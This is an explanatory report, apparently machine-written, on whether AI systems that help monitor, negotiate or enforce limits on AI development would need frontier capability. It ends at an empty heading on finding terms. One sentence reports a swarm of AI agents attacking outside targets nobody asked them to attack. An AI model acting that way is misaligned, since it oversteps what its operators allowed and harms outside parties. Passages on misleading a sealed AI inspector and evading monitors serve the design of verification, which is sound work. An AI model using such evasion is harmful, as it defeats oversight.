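# The bootstrapping problem for AI systems that help limit AI development

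## What the bootstrapping problem is

Capability restraint means deliberately slowing, steering or stopping the development of more capable AI when safety requires it. Companies or governments that want to practise it together have to agree on limits, check that everyone keeps to them, and respond when someone breaks them. AI systems could do part of that work. The bootstrapping problem is the objection that an AI system strong enough to help would itself have to be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models in existence, and that building it could speed up the race the limits are meant to stop. The name comes from the old image of a man lifting himself by his own bootstraps. The problem is clearest for Ben Goertzel's proposed "AI Nanny", a system somewhat smarter than people that would hold back anything smarter still, but it can also arise for much simpler tools.

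### Capability restraint and the work that supports it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the fourth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, treats capability restraint as one of three "security factors". Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development carries. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety depends on it. At any time, developers know how to build a certain range of systems safely, and the most capable system anyone has built marks the frontier. Safety progress widens the safe range, risk evaluation lets developers judge how close the frontier is to the limit of that range, and capability restraint keeps the frontier within it.

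Carlsmith also describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, capable AI speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. In the safety loop, people use the AI they can already handle safely to strengthen the three factors, which lets them handle the next generation safely too. The bootstrapping problem starts because people can also use a model built for the safety loop in the capabilities loop, unless somebody prevents it.

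Carlsmith lists several ways AI labour could support restraint. AI forecasts and advice could make an individual developer more cautious, and AI could help communicate the risks. AI systems could also negotiate, find deals that benefit every side, and design mechanisms that make promises credible. They could help invent technology for monitoring and enforcement, such as on-chip monitoring, inspections that protect privacy, and cyberattacks that shut down dangerous projects. In the extreme case, they would serve in the militaries that enforce a ban.

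Restraint support is work that makes limits on AI development easier to agree, check or enforce, whether people or AI systems do it. It comes in three kinds:

- **Monitoring** is finding out whether anyone is breaking a limit. A speed camera does this on a road. For AI, it could mean searching satellite images for undeclared data centres.
- **Coordination** is reaching a limit that the parties accept, as a mediator does when she helps separated parents to settle who has the children at Christmas. An AI system might do the same for two governments that cannot agree on how much training to allow.
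- **Enforcement** is making a violation stop, or making it cost too much. A wheel clamp is a small example; cutting off a violator's supply of AI chips would be a large one.

Carlsmith groups monitoring and enforcement together. It is better to separate them when asking how capable an AI must be to help with each, because finding a hidden data centre and shutting it down are very different tasks.

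A single cautious developer can slow down without any of this. Carlsmith, who works at the AI developer Anthropic but speaks only for himself in the series, calls one form of such restraint "burning a lead" in the tenth essay. A company that is ahead uses its lead time to work on safety, which it can do only until its rivals catch up. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), of the 80,000 Hours podcast, adds that a company slowing down alone loses more ground as AI takes over AI research. A company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but if its rival's AI could do all the research, the rival might make several months' worth of progress in that time.

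Collective restraint avoids this, and how hard it is to achieve depends on what the parties want. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the common description of the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Carlsmith doubts that AI development has to work this way. Suppose a country puts the risk of human extinction at 50% if it builds superintelligent AI first and at 60% if its rival does. If the rival is racing, there is a strong case for racing too. But if the risk falls to 10% when neither side rushes, a country whose rival is holding back would add 40 percentage points of extinction risk by rushing.

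If extinction has a value of 0 and a world order on one's own terms has a value of 1, then rushing alone is worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the compromise world that follows it. Mutual restraint is therefore better if the compromise world is worth more than about 0.56. Each side wants to cooperate if the other will and to race if the other will race, which game theorists call a stag hunt.

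The difference matters for restraint support. In a stag hunt, each side lacks confidence in the other, so verification (the process by which one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping it) may be nearly enough. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side would cheat even on a partner it trusted, so confidence does not help and only enforcement changes the incentives. Carlsmith points to a case worse than either, in which a party does not believe in the danger and would not want even a joint slowdown.

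### The four premises

The bootstrapping objection contains four separate claims:

1. The work needs AI capability at or beyond the frontier.
2. Getting that capability requires development that would not otherwise happen.
3. That development costs more time or safety than the restraint gains.
4. The parties whom the limits would bind would trust no available builder.

The argument works only if premises 1, 2 and 3 are all true. If existing models can do the work, nobody has to train a stronger one, and premise 1 is false. If the work needs a stronger model but companies will train it anyway because customers will pay for it, the restraint project adds little or nothing to the race, and premise 2 is false. Even if premises 1 and 2 are both true, the project's benefits may still outweigh its harms.

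For time, at least, the price is easy to write down. Let *G* be the time that a working limit would gain, *p* the chance that the new system brings about a limit that would otherwise have failed, and *C* the time lost because building the system brings dangerous AI closer. In expectation the project gains time only if

*p* × *G* > *C*.

If building a system loses two months and the limit it might secure is worth a year, the system needs a better than one-in-six chance of securing that limit. The loss, *C*, occurs as soon as the developer builds the system, but the gain, *G*, comes only if the parties adopt the limit and keep it. An estimate of *p*, the chance of success, therefore has to include the politics as well as the engineering. Losses of safety are harder to measure in months. For instance, a new frontier model is another model that thieves could steal, even if it never speeds up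 anyone's research.

Carlsmith gives some support to premise 3, though he favours using frontier AI for safety. He hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety greatly but, given safeguards, cannot disempower humanity, and he sees reasons to save restraint until then. But he concedes that plans to race ahead and stop at the last moment "justifiably invite skepticism", partly because racing creates momentum. Early limits might also make later ones easier, since the parties would have had practice and begun work on the infrastructure. If so, a project that delays restraint until a better tool exists has a downside that *C* does not include.

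Premise 4 can defeat a proposal even when premises 1 to 3 are all false. Suppose an American company builds a monitoring system that runs on today's models, contributes nothing to the AI race and never makes a mistake. If the Chinese government believes that the system will pass its secrets to Washington or overlook American violations, it will not let the system into its data centres, and there will be no agreement to monitor. Premise 4 matters only where the work depends on the consent of the party under restraint. It does not apply, for example, to a government that monitors a rival with its own satellites, because this does not require the rival's trust.

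### Why the question is now practical

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement with 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories warned that AI research might soon be automated, that competition keeps each company and country from slowing alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. As Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), they were asking to prepare for coordination, not to change the pace immediately. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei did call for a slower pace, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and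 a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan starts with evaluators embedded in each company and extends to coordination among democracies and then worldwide. Anyone who builds the tools the signatories want will have to decide which of them should be AI systems and how capable those systems should be.

Amodei's case for slowing now resembles the case for waiting until AI is useful. He argues that a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for people to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, while people can learn a lot from current models. But his argument is about alignment research, and it does not follow that inspecting data centres would have been pointless in 2023.

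The debate that followed has addressed every premise. The most direct evidence on premise 1 came within days of the letter. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argued that the US government could already require American companies to pace development, "with essentially no further preparation". Its simplest option is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models, to serve outside customers. A looser option would reserve, for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety work whose code and results the companies must publish, and outside auditors would check the shares. These schemes depend far more on access and legal authority than on advanced technology. The proposals are tentative, the product of about a week's work, and they concern companies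 that a government can order to grant access. They are much less applicable to a hidden project in another country.

Premises 2 and 3 came up when Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), defended Anthropic's strategy of leading the industry in order to improve its safety practices. He acknowledged that a leading company has more influence, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He believes that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, though he also heads a company that sells frontier models. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, which is a poor trade if the safety practices they copy are inadequate. The same objection would apply to a company that offered to build a frontier system to help limit AI development.

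Such a system could speed up other developers. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work. By those figures, following American work keeps them about seven months closer. Their methods include training on American models' outputs, stealing secrets and reading what American developers publish. This raises *C*, because an advance at the frontier also helps other companies. It raises *G* too, because an American slowdown would leave the followers with less to copy.

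Amodei's second essay also proposes a rule that would affect *C*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, with an exception for safety work. Such a rule is meant to let the safety loop run while delaying the capabilities loop. Legislators would have to decide whether restraint support counts as safety work.

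The signs for premise 4 are poor. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which published its own call for shared limits on the same day, complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals keep comparable standards. These competitors share a country and a legal system. China is openly distrustful and calls the idea a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026).

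So far, limits on AI development are mostly voluntary. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story published by WPXI. The story also cites an estimate by METR, an evaluation nonprofit, that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year ago. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs after the November elections (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, 2026). But President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

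Premise 1 may be true of one kind of restraint support and false of another, so monitoring, coordination and enforcement each have their own section, in that order. The report then compares restraint support with automated alignment research, which uses AI systems to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The comparison bears on premises 1 and 2 because, if developers are pursuing that research anyway and it needs the stronger AI, restraint support may require no extra development. Next come premises 2 and 3, which depend on whether the builder uses an existing model, adapts one or trains a new one. The section on who could be trusted to build and run the system covers premise 4.

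## Monitoring: how capable an AI must be to help detect violations

Premise 1 of the bootstrapping objection is that the work needs AI at or beyond the frontier. Whether this is true of monitoring depends on what an inspector has to do. She must find the chips and the data centres that house them, establish what the chips are running, and investigate whatever looks wrong. Much of this needs no AI. An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), found that governments could probably verify many international agreements without speculative advances in technology, though they would need a few years of serious effort before they could verify rules on AI in data centres.

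### The six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the think tank RAND, deal with computing on a large scale, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. They split the inspector's task in two. She must confirm that the operator's declared uses are genuine and within the rules, and she must confirm that there are no undeclared uses, whether inside known data centres or in hidden ones. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could verify compliance on its own if states built it fully:

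| Layer | Where the evidence comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Records that the chip itself produces | The parties may distrust the supplier, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments, plus partial re-running of declared work | Technical problems remain, and the re-running needs a separate trusted cluster |
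| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Success depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between what staff tell inspectors | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties can hardly check it |

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, since they need no new technology. The three technical layers will probably remain possible to circumvent until research and engineering advance substantially. Baker and colleagues list what is missing, including chip designs that outsiders can vet, suitable taps and sensors, small computing clusters that both sides can guard, and software to analyse the evidence. Strong AI might speed up that engineering, but the finished devices would not need to contain it.

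### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), advises governments to concentrate on tracking chips, because secret data centres may be hard to detect. Several small sites can also share one training run, which makes any single building a poor target for monitoring. The supply chain for advanced AI chips is narrow, so a monitor can follow them from the factory. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Later, chips might report their own location by measuring how quickly they exchange messages with servers around the world. That would spare the host country the visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its reports.

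MIRI's researchers have also drafted an agreement for inspectors to verify, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer performs) and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to be kept at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, if each performed a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

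The coalition would look for the chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence, measurements of power consumption, inspections on demand and whistleblowers. Governments know how to do all of this without AI, but present models can make it faster. For instance, a customs service could have a language model compare a chip maker's sales records with import declarations and list the mismatches. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors could direct AI agents to read a company's data and flag possible violations for further review. An article on biological weapons in the Georgetown Security Studies Review similarly recommends that AI help people sort and interpret the evidence but never decide whether a state has complied.

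A stronger system would detect more violations only where evidence exists and present models overlook it. If a batch of chips left the factory before anyone kept records, and no document or photograph shows where it went, a stronger model would have no evidence to analyze. More records and inspectors would help more than a better model.

Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today, but nobody has tested this. They accept that AI progress could weaken the agreement, because algorithms improve and a training run of 10^24 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. A better monitor would not solve this. The coalition would have to lower its thresholds or slow the research that improves algorithms, and the draft agreement restricts such research.

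Premise 1 looks most plausible for the restriction on research. Ideas need no factories or power stations, and an inspector who finds an unfamiliar piece of mathematics may not be able to tell whether it would make AI training ten times cheaper. An AI that could tell would need to understand AI research about as well as the people doing it. The alternative is to rely on whistleblowers and interviews, as governments already must when they look for other kinds of secret research.

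### Establishing what the chips run

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out how they are being used. An agreement might allow inference, which means running a finished model for its users, but forbid large-scale training. The United Nations brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the division of compute between training and inference among the things inspectors can verify now or in the near future.

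The crudest method limits how fast chips can exchange data, without examining the work they do. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge quantities of data, while a chatbot's answers are small. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections would carry text but not the updates that training requires. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code, and the method uses no AI.

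Power consumption can also help reveal violations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that monitors can currently distinguish training from inference by their computational signatures, but warns that the two may grow more alike. Researchers are now testing such methods against deliberate deception. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings from an Nvidia H200 chip that include training hidden inside declared inference. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) counts any energy that the declared work does not explain as energy that might have gone into hidden work. For the kinds of hidden work that it measured, each unexplained joule supported about a fifth as many operations as the most pessimistic accounting would allow. How tightly a power meter can limit cheating therefore depends heavily on what the verifier can assume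 about the hidden work. None of this requires a frontier model. A small program trained on labelled recordings can classify power traces, and Scher and Thiergart point out that temporary access to the operator's code would supply the labels.

Recomputation can give stronger evidence. The verifier takes something that the operator claims a model produced, runs the same model on the same input, and sees whether the result matches. MIRI's Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a system that would work roughly like this:

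1. The operator registers a model's exact weights (the numbers that training has fixed) and the software that runs it. From then on they are frozen.
2. Network taps copy the data that enters and leaves the servers and turn it into hashes, short fingerprints that change if the data change. The verifier receives the hashes, and the operator keeps the data.
3. The verifier picks outputs at random and challenges the operator to account for them.
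4. The operator loads the matching data into an isolated computer inside the data centre, which repeats the calculation. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the building.

*If you can't trust then verify*, a plain-language description of a similar scheme, imagines thousands of these challenges a day.

Recomputation can distinguish inference from training because training needs far more input data. Anyone who has the frozen weights can reproduce a conversation from little more than its text. Models process text as tokens, which are fragments of words that take up about two bytes each, so even a conversation of a million tokens is only about 2 megabytes. Training on a trillion tokens, which is not many by current standards, takes about 2 terabytes, a million times as much. An operator could try to disguise training as a long series of small jobs, but each job would need the partly trained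 model as an input, which is roughly 10 to 20 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A verifier could therefore exclude ordinary training at this scale by accepting only jobs that need no more than a few megabytes beyond the frozen weights. Video would require a higher limit, which would weaken the test.

Random sampling reduces the work of verification. If the verifier checks one output in a thousand, an operator who falsifies 5,000 outputs has less than a 1% chance of escaping detection. Cankaya favors sampling because a state that has signed an agreement wants its cheating to stay secret, so being caught even once defeats that aim. Such a state will not cheat if the chance of detection times the loss from being caught is greater than its expected gain.

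The checking machine needs very little intelligence for this, since it only has to run an existing model and compare two results. The difficulties are in the engineering. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, so an honest rerun may not match exactly, and a cheat can blame the mismatch on rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrated identical outputs under fixed conditions, which reduces the check to a pass or fail. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's paper on the forum LessWrong, objected that exact replay across a whole fleet is much harder, since one unpredictable component in the software breaks it. Training is harder still. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a way to verify training, accepts small numerical differences because exact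 replay is difficult in software optimised for speed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) calculates that taps built from commercially available parts could cover clusters of more than 100,000 chips. But it estimates that an operator could still hide tens of megabits per second of data in a busy cluster's ordinary outputs. This is a serious gap, because even at 10 megabits per second an operator could move a terabyte out in about nine days. Cankaya's targets, which nobody has yet met, are for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install.

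The first pilots are under way, according to their builders. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published after the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, reports that the company is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200s. It also says the startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed of H100 servers for a government-funded red team to attack. The red team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. The work is still in progress, and Amodo gives no detection rates. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, an earlier research note by Cankaya, listed basic questions that were still open, such as whether a tapped optical signal needs amplification and whether manufacturers could produce enough taps in time.

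Language models become useful when the rules concern the purpose of the work. According to Cankaya, the hardest violation to detect is the use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, such as a secret propaganda campaign. A hash cannot reveal a purpose, so something has to read the text. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day, far too many for people to read. Scher and Thiergart compare the necessary classifiers to the trust-and-safety filters that AI companies already run on their own services. The models behind such filters have to be fast and cheap to run, so they are usually smaller than the models they monitor.

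Limits on what a model can do are harder to check than limits on compute. MIRI's *Summary*, an updated plain-language version of the 2024 report, notes that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. An agreement that banned models above a certain level of skill at AI research, for example, might need strong AI to design and grade the tests. This gives negotiators who worry about bootstrapping a reason to prefer limits on chips and training runs.

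### AI models as confidential inspectors

If recomputation fails to reproduce a batch of outputs from one site, the cause may be cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the auditing software. Cankaya warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a violation, while cheaters would have little to fear if they could always blame a fault. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive steps that ends in a finding of error or malice.

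Without AI, the intrusive steps consist of people questioning staff and reading code. But a human inspector who has read a rival's training code cannot forget it. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a model that retains nothing. The two sides agree on the model, a prompt and a list of permitted outputs. The model then reads the secret material inside a sealed environment and gives its answer. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator checks whether a business stores its customers' private data unsafely. The model sees the code and the database, and it can output only "YES" or "NO".

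Cryptography can already answer precise questions about private data without revealing the data, such as which of two people has more money, but it becomes impractical when the question concerns the meaning of messy documents. An AI model can be used for such questions, but it gives a weaker guarantee, because its verdict depends on the quality of the model and the security of the environment it runs in, whereas a cryptographic protocol relies on mathematical assumptions.

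In their own test, Shumailov and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024, a thousand random networks of points and asked whether a proposed colouring gave different colours to every pair of connected points. The model was right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually right (83%), but it recognised only 14% of the correct ones. An inspector with that error rate would wrongly accuse most of the honest sites. Current models are far stronger. However, the model was more often able to write a correct program for checking the colouring, which suggests using ordinary software for exact questions and reserving the model for questions that require reading.

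Others have since built working versions. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran language models inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor that outside software cannot read and that can prove which program they are running. A sealed model could still reveal secrets in its answers, so they trained the model to resist repeating secrets and added a monitor that rewrites any answer that paraphrases one. In three test applications, leakage became negligible, and the model's performance on other tasks fell by less than 6 percentage points. But the design requires every party to trust the chip's manufacturer, and it does not protect against leaks through timing or power use. China would have little reason to trust an American manufacturer. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust any commercial vendor, and proposes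 that each side repeat the calculation on its own hardware and cross-check the results.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) restricts the output more severely. Its AI auditor answers only true-or-false questions, and a cap on the number of questions limits a hostile verifier to extracting about 80 bits per session, equivalent to ten letters of text. That is too little to steal a model's weights, but it might be enough for a short secret, and a verifier could extract more over many sessions. The paper also stresses that the quality of the audit depends heavily on how capable the auditor is.

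Software also exists for agreeing on the questions. In *Auditor in a box*, both parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, steps and outputs before either hands over any data. An article in Lawfare describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran code on private data from several organisations, and all three could inspect the code. Inspecting code in advance is easier than predicting what a language model will do. *Auditor in a box* therefore separates the security problem of making sure the agreed model is running from the alignment problem of making sure it does what the parties expect. The alignment problem is especially difficult in an inspection because the inspected party may have written everything the model reads, which gives that party many chances to mislead the model.

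The need for trust also limits how advanced the inspector can be. Shumailov and colleagues note that a fully checkable system of this kind can only use models whose weights are known. A company's best private model is therefore unsuitable unless the company publishes it. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, is the natural choice, although someone planning to cheat could download the same model and practise fooling it.

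### How reliable the inspector must be

Suppose an agreement covers 2,000 sites, two of which are violating it. An AI inspector flags 95% of violating sites and 1% of compliant ones. On average, it would flag 1.9 violating sites and about 20 compliant ones, so only about 9% of the sites it flags would be violating the agreement.

Making the inspector better at spotting violations would hardly raise the share of its alarms that are true. Even if it caught every violation, only two of its 22 alarms, about 9%, would be true, because there are so many honest sites that could trigger false alarms. Suppose that a second check, independent of the first but with the same error rates, examines every site where the first raised an alarm. On average, it would confirm about 1.8 of the true alarms and 0.2 of the false ones, so 90% of the remaining alarms would be true. To achieve the same result with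 one check, its developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01%.

It may therefore be much cheaper to add a second check than to make the first one more capable, but the two checks have to be independent. Two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. If half of the false alarms have a cause that affects both checks, about ten false alarms pass both, and only 15% of the remaining alarms are true. Two different models reading the same files may also share some mistakes. A power meter, a network tap and a whistleblower are much less likely to be wrong for the same reason, which is why Baker and colleagues want layers that use different kinds of evidence.

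Requiring both checks to agree also reduces detection from 95% to about 90%. With two violators, there is nearly a one-in-five chance of missing at least one. If a single missed violation could be disastrous, it is better to investigate every site where either check raises an alarm. That catches 99.75% of violators but produces about 40 false alarms, each of which people would have to resolve.

How reliable the model must be depends on what happens after an alarm. An inspectorate covering 2,000 sites could manage forty extra visits a year, though they would be a nuisance. If the first alarm triggered sanctions automatically, the same 1% error rate would lead to sanctions against about ten innocent operators for every guilty one. A developer who claims that monitoring requires a much stronger model should first explain why a second kind of evidence, or a human visit, would not be enough.

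### Whether better analysis narrows the room for agreement

More reliable checks may still make the parties less willing to sign. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, cites the 1963 nuclear test ban talks as a warning. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were a way to distinguish underground tests from earthquakes, but also an opportunity to spy. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests.

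Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance. Records of chip use would show whether a run had stayed below the threshold, but they could also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power. Learning an inspected party's secrets in this way, from data collected only to check compliance, is collateral inference. AI makes such inference easier, and a rival can store the data until it has a better model to analyse them.

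Daley describes the result as a feedback loop. Fear of spying leads the inspected country to restrict its data, which makes the other side less certain that the country is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better analysis speeds up the loop, and "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement".

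The argument rests on history and reasoning rather than measurement, but the mechanism is plausible, which gives a builder a reason not to seek the most capable monitor available. Using a weak monitor would not solve the problem, however, because if Chinese compliance data reach the US government, it can analyse them with any American model, whatever the official monitor is. The danger depends on which data leave the site, so a strong model that reads everything in a sealed room and releases one word may give away less than a simple program that sends its logs abroad.

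Daley asks for something similar, which he calls "filterability": the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He considers filterability unproven against a hostile state, and he expects some leakage regardless, since even a series of reports on compliance alone can reveal a laboratory's pattern of activity. He also points out that governments have to decide how much certainty is enough, because no error rate can settle that, and that opponents of an agreement can always name another way to cheat.

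### Keeping up with AI-assisted concealment

A covert project (AI development hidden from the parties to an agreement that forbids it) could use a frontier model to avoid detection, in which case inspectors may need one too. Scher and Thiergart list the threats from highly capable AI among the core difficulties of verification.

How much AI helps a violator depends on the kind of evidence being checked. A violator with AI still needs chips and electricity, and cannot make a false output match an exact recomputation. AI may help a violator attack the monitoring equipment, and Cankaya concedes that a state could secretly rehearse such attacks on a replica, but each attempt on the real system would have to defeat every layer at once. If a violator uses AI to find more efficient training methods, the training run may stay within the agreed limit, so the limit would have to change, as with the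 thresholds in MIRI's draft.

The capability of the inspector's model relative to the violator's matters most when the evidence is material the violator wrote, such as code, records and explanations. An inspector relying on a weak model could be outmatched. Even so, inspectors may not need to develop a new model. If the agreement has stopped the frontier from advancing, a violator starts with nothing better than the best permitted model, and a covert project must avoid detection until it has trained a better one. If the agreement lets development continue, as Daley's does, companies will keep producing stronger models for their customers, and the inspectorate can adopt them as they are released.

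The sealed inspector is the weak point because it must be a model that both sides can examine, while the violator may have a better private one. Its finding of no violations at a site therefore deserves less confidence than a matching recomputation or a chip count.

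## Coordination: what AI can add to bargaining over limits

Inspectors can only check a limit that the parties have accepted. AI could help negotiators agree on one by forecasting what will happen without a deal, looking for terms that both sides prefer to no deal, drafting commitments precise enough for an inspector to check, and explaining the risks to leaders and the public. Current models can do some of each. Whether a stronger model would add much depends on what is preventing a deal.

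### The two-country example

Carlsmith's two-country example can also show how confident a government must be in its rival before it holds back. The chances of survival in the table below follow from his figures. He does not put numbers on how much the government values each outcome, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose the government values a world order on its own terms at 1, a shared order at 0.7, the rival's order at 0.4 and extinction at 0. Suppose also that it finishes first if it rushes.

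| What happens | Chance of survival | Value of surviving | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government rushes | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Both hold back | 90% | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| It holds back and the rival rushes | 40% | 0.4 | 0.16 |

If *q* is the probability that the rival will hold back, then holding back is worth

0.63*q* + 0.16(1 − *q*) = 0.16 + 0.47*q*.

This is more than the 0.50 from rushing only if *q* is above about 72%. A government that puts *q* at 60% should rush, because holding back is worth only 0.44. At 80%, it should hold back, because holding back is worth 0.54. A tool that moved the government's estimate from 60% to 80% would therefore change its decision without changing its values or its view of the danger. The rival has to make a similar calculation, so the tool must convince both governments. The tool must also be right, because if the true probability is still 60%,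 the government will hold back when it should rush.

Other changes would lower the confidence the government needs. If negotiators found better terms, so that the shared order was worth 0.8, the threshold would fall from 72% to 61%. It would also fall to 61% if early warning of cheating let the government respond in time, raising the value of being cheated from 0.16 to 0.30. Both changes together would lower it to 48%.

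None of this helps with a government that denies the risk. If it thinks extinction is impossible, rushing is worth 1 and a shared order is worth 0.7, so it will rush even if it is certain that the rival will not. Better terms cannot change its mind, because it would have to prefer the compromise to getting its own way on everything. Many governments that accept there is some risk would also rush against a rival they trust completely. If a government thinks, as in the original example, that mutual restraint would cut the risk to a fifth of what it is when the government rushes, it will still rush if it puts the risk from rushing below about 35%. It would hold back only if it came to believe the danger was greater or stood to lose more by rushing.

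### Forecasting what happens without a deal

Forecasting tournaments test models on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) puts the same questions to language models and to superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In an October 2025 update from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up in about November 2026, with a plausible range of December 2025 to January 2028. In the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, a system from the British startup Mantic came eighth among more than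 500 entrants. Models have improved a lot since then, so these results probably understate what they can do now.

Negotiators would like a model to forecast what would happen without a deal. Forecasting tournaments can show who forecasts well because their questions usually resolve within months. The negotiators' question resolves only if there is no deal, and if a forecast of extinction proved correct, nobody would survive to score it. Yet the decision can depend heavily on that forecast. If the government in the example put the risk from its own rushing at 40% instead of 50%, rushing would be worth 0.60, and it would need to be 94% confident in its rival before holding back. A ten-point disagreement about a risk that nobody can check could therefore reduce the chance of restraint by more than a well-designed agreement could restore.

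A forecasting tool is more useful on smaller questions, such as how many advanced chips a rival's factories will produce next year or whether a particular data centre will open by June. Existing models can attempt these questions, and both sides could check the tool's record on them before relying on it.

Forecasts of the rival's behaviour can also be self-fulfilling. Carlsmith warns that in a stag hunt such as the two-country example, assuming that an opponent will defect can cause the defection. If both governments' advisers used a model that put the chance of the other side's restraint at 50%, both governments would rush, and the forecast would look too optimistic. A tool could reduce this danger by reporting what the rival would probably do under each of several policies, including a public offer to stop.

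A forecast or recommendation that favours the country where the model was made is a sign that the tool is failing. The bias can also run the other way. In the *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues gave seven language models 400 expert-written scenarios. The models, most of them American, often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and the United Kingdom. A buyer can test for either bias by swapping the countries' names in a scenario and keeping the other facts the same. If the advice changes, the developer should have to explain why.

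### Finding terms that both sides prefer

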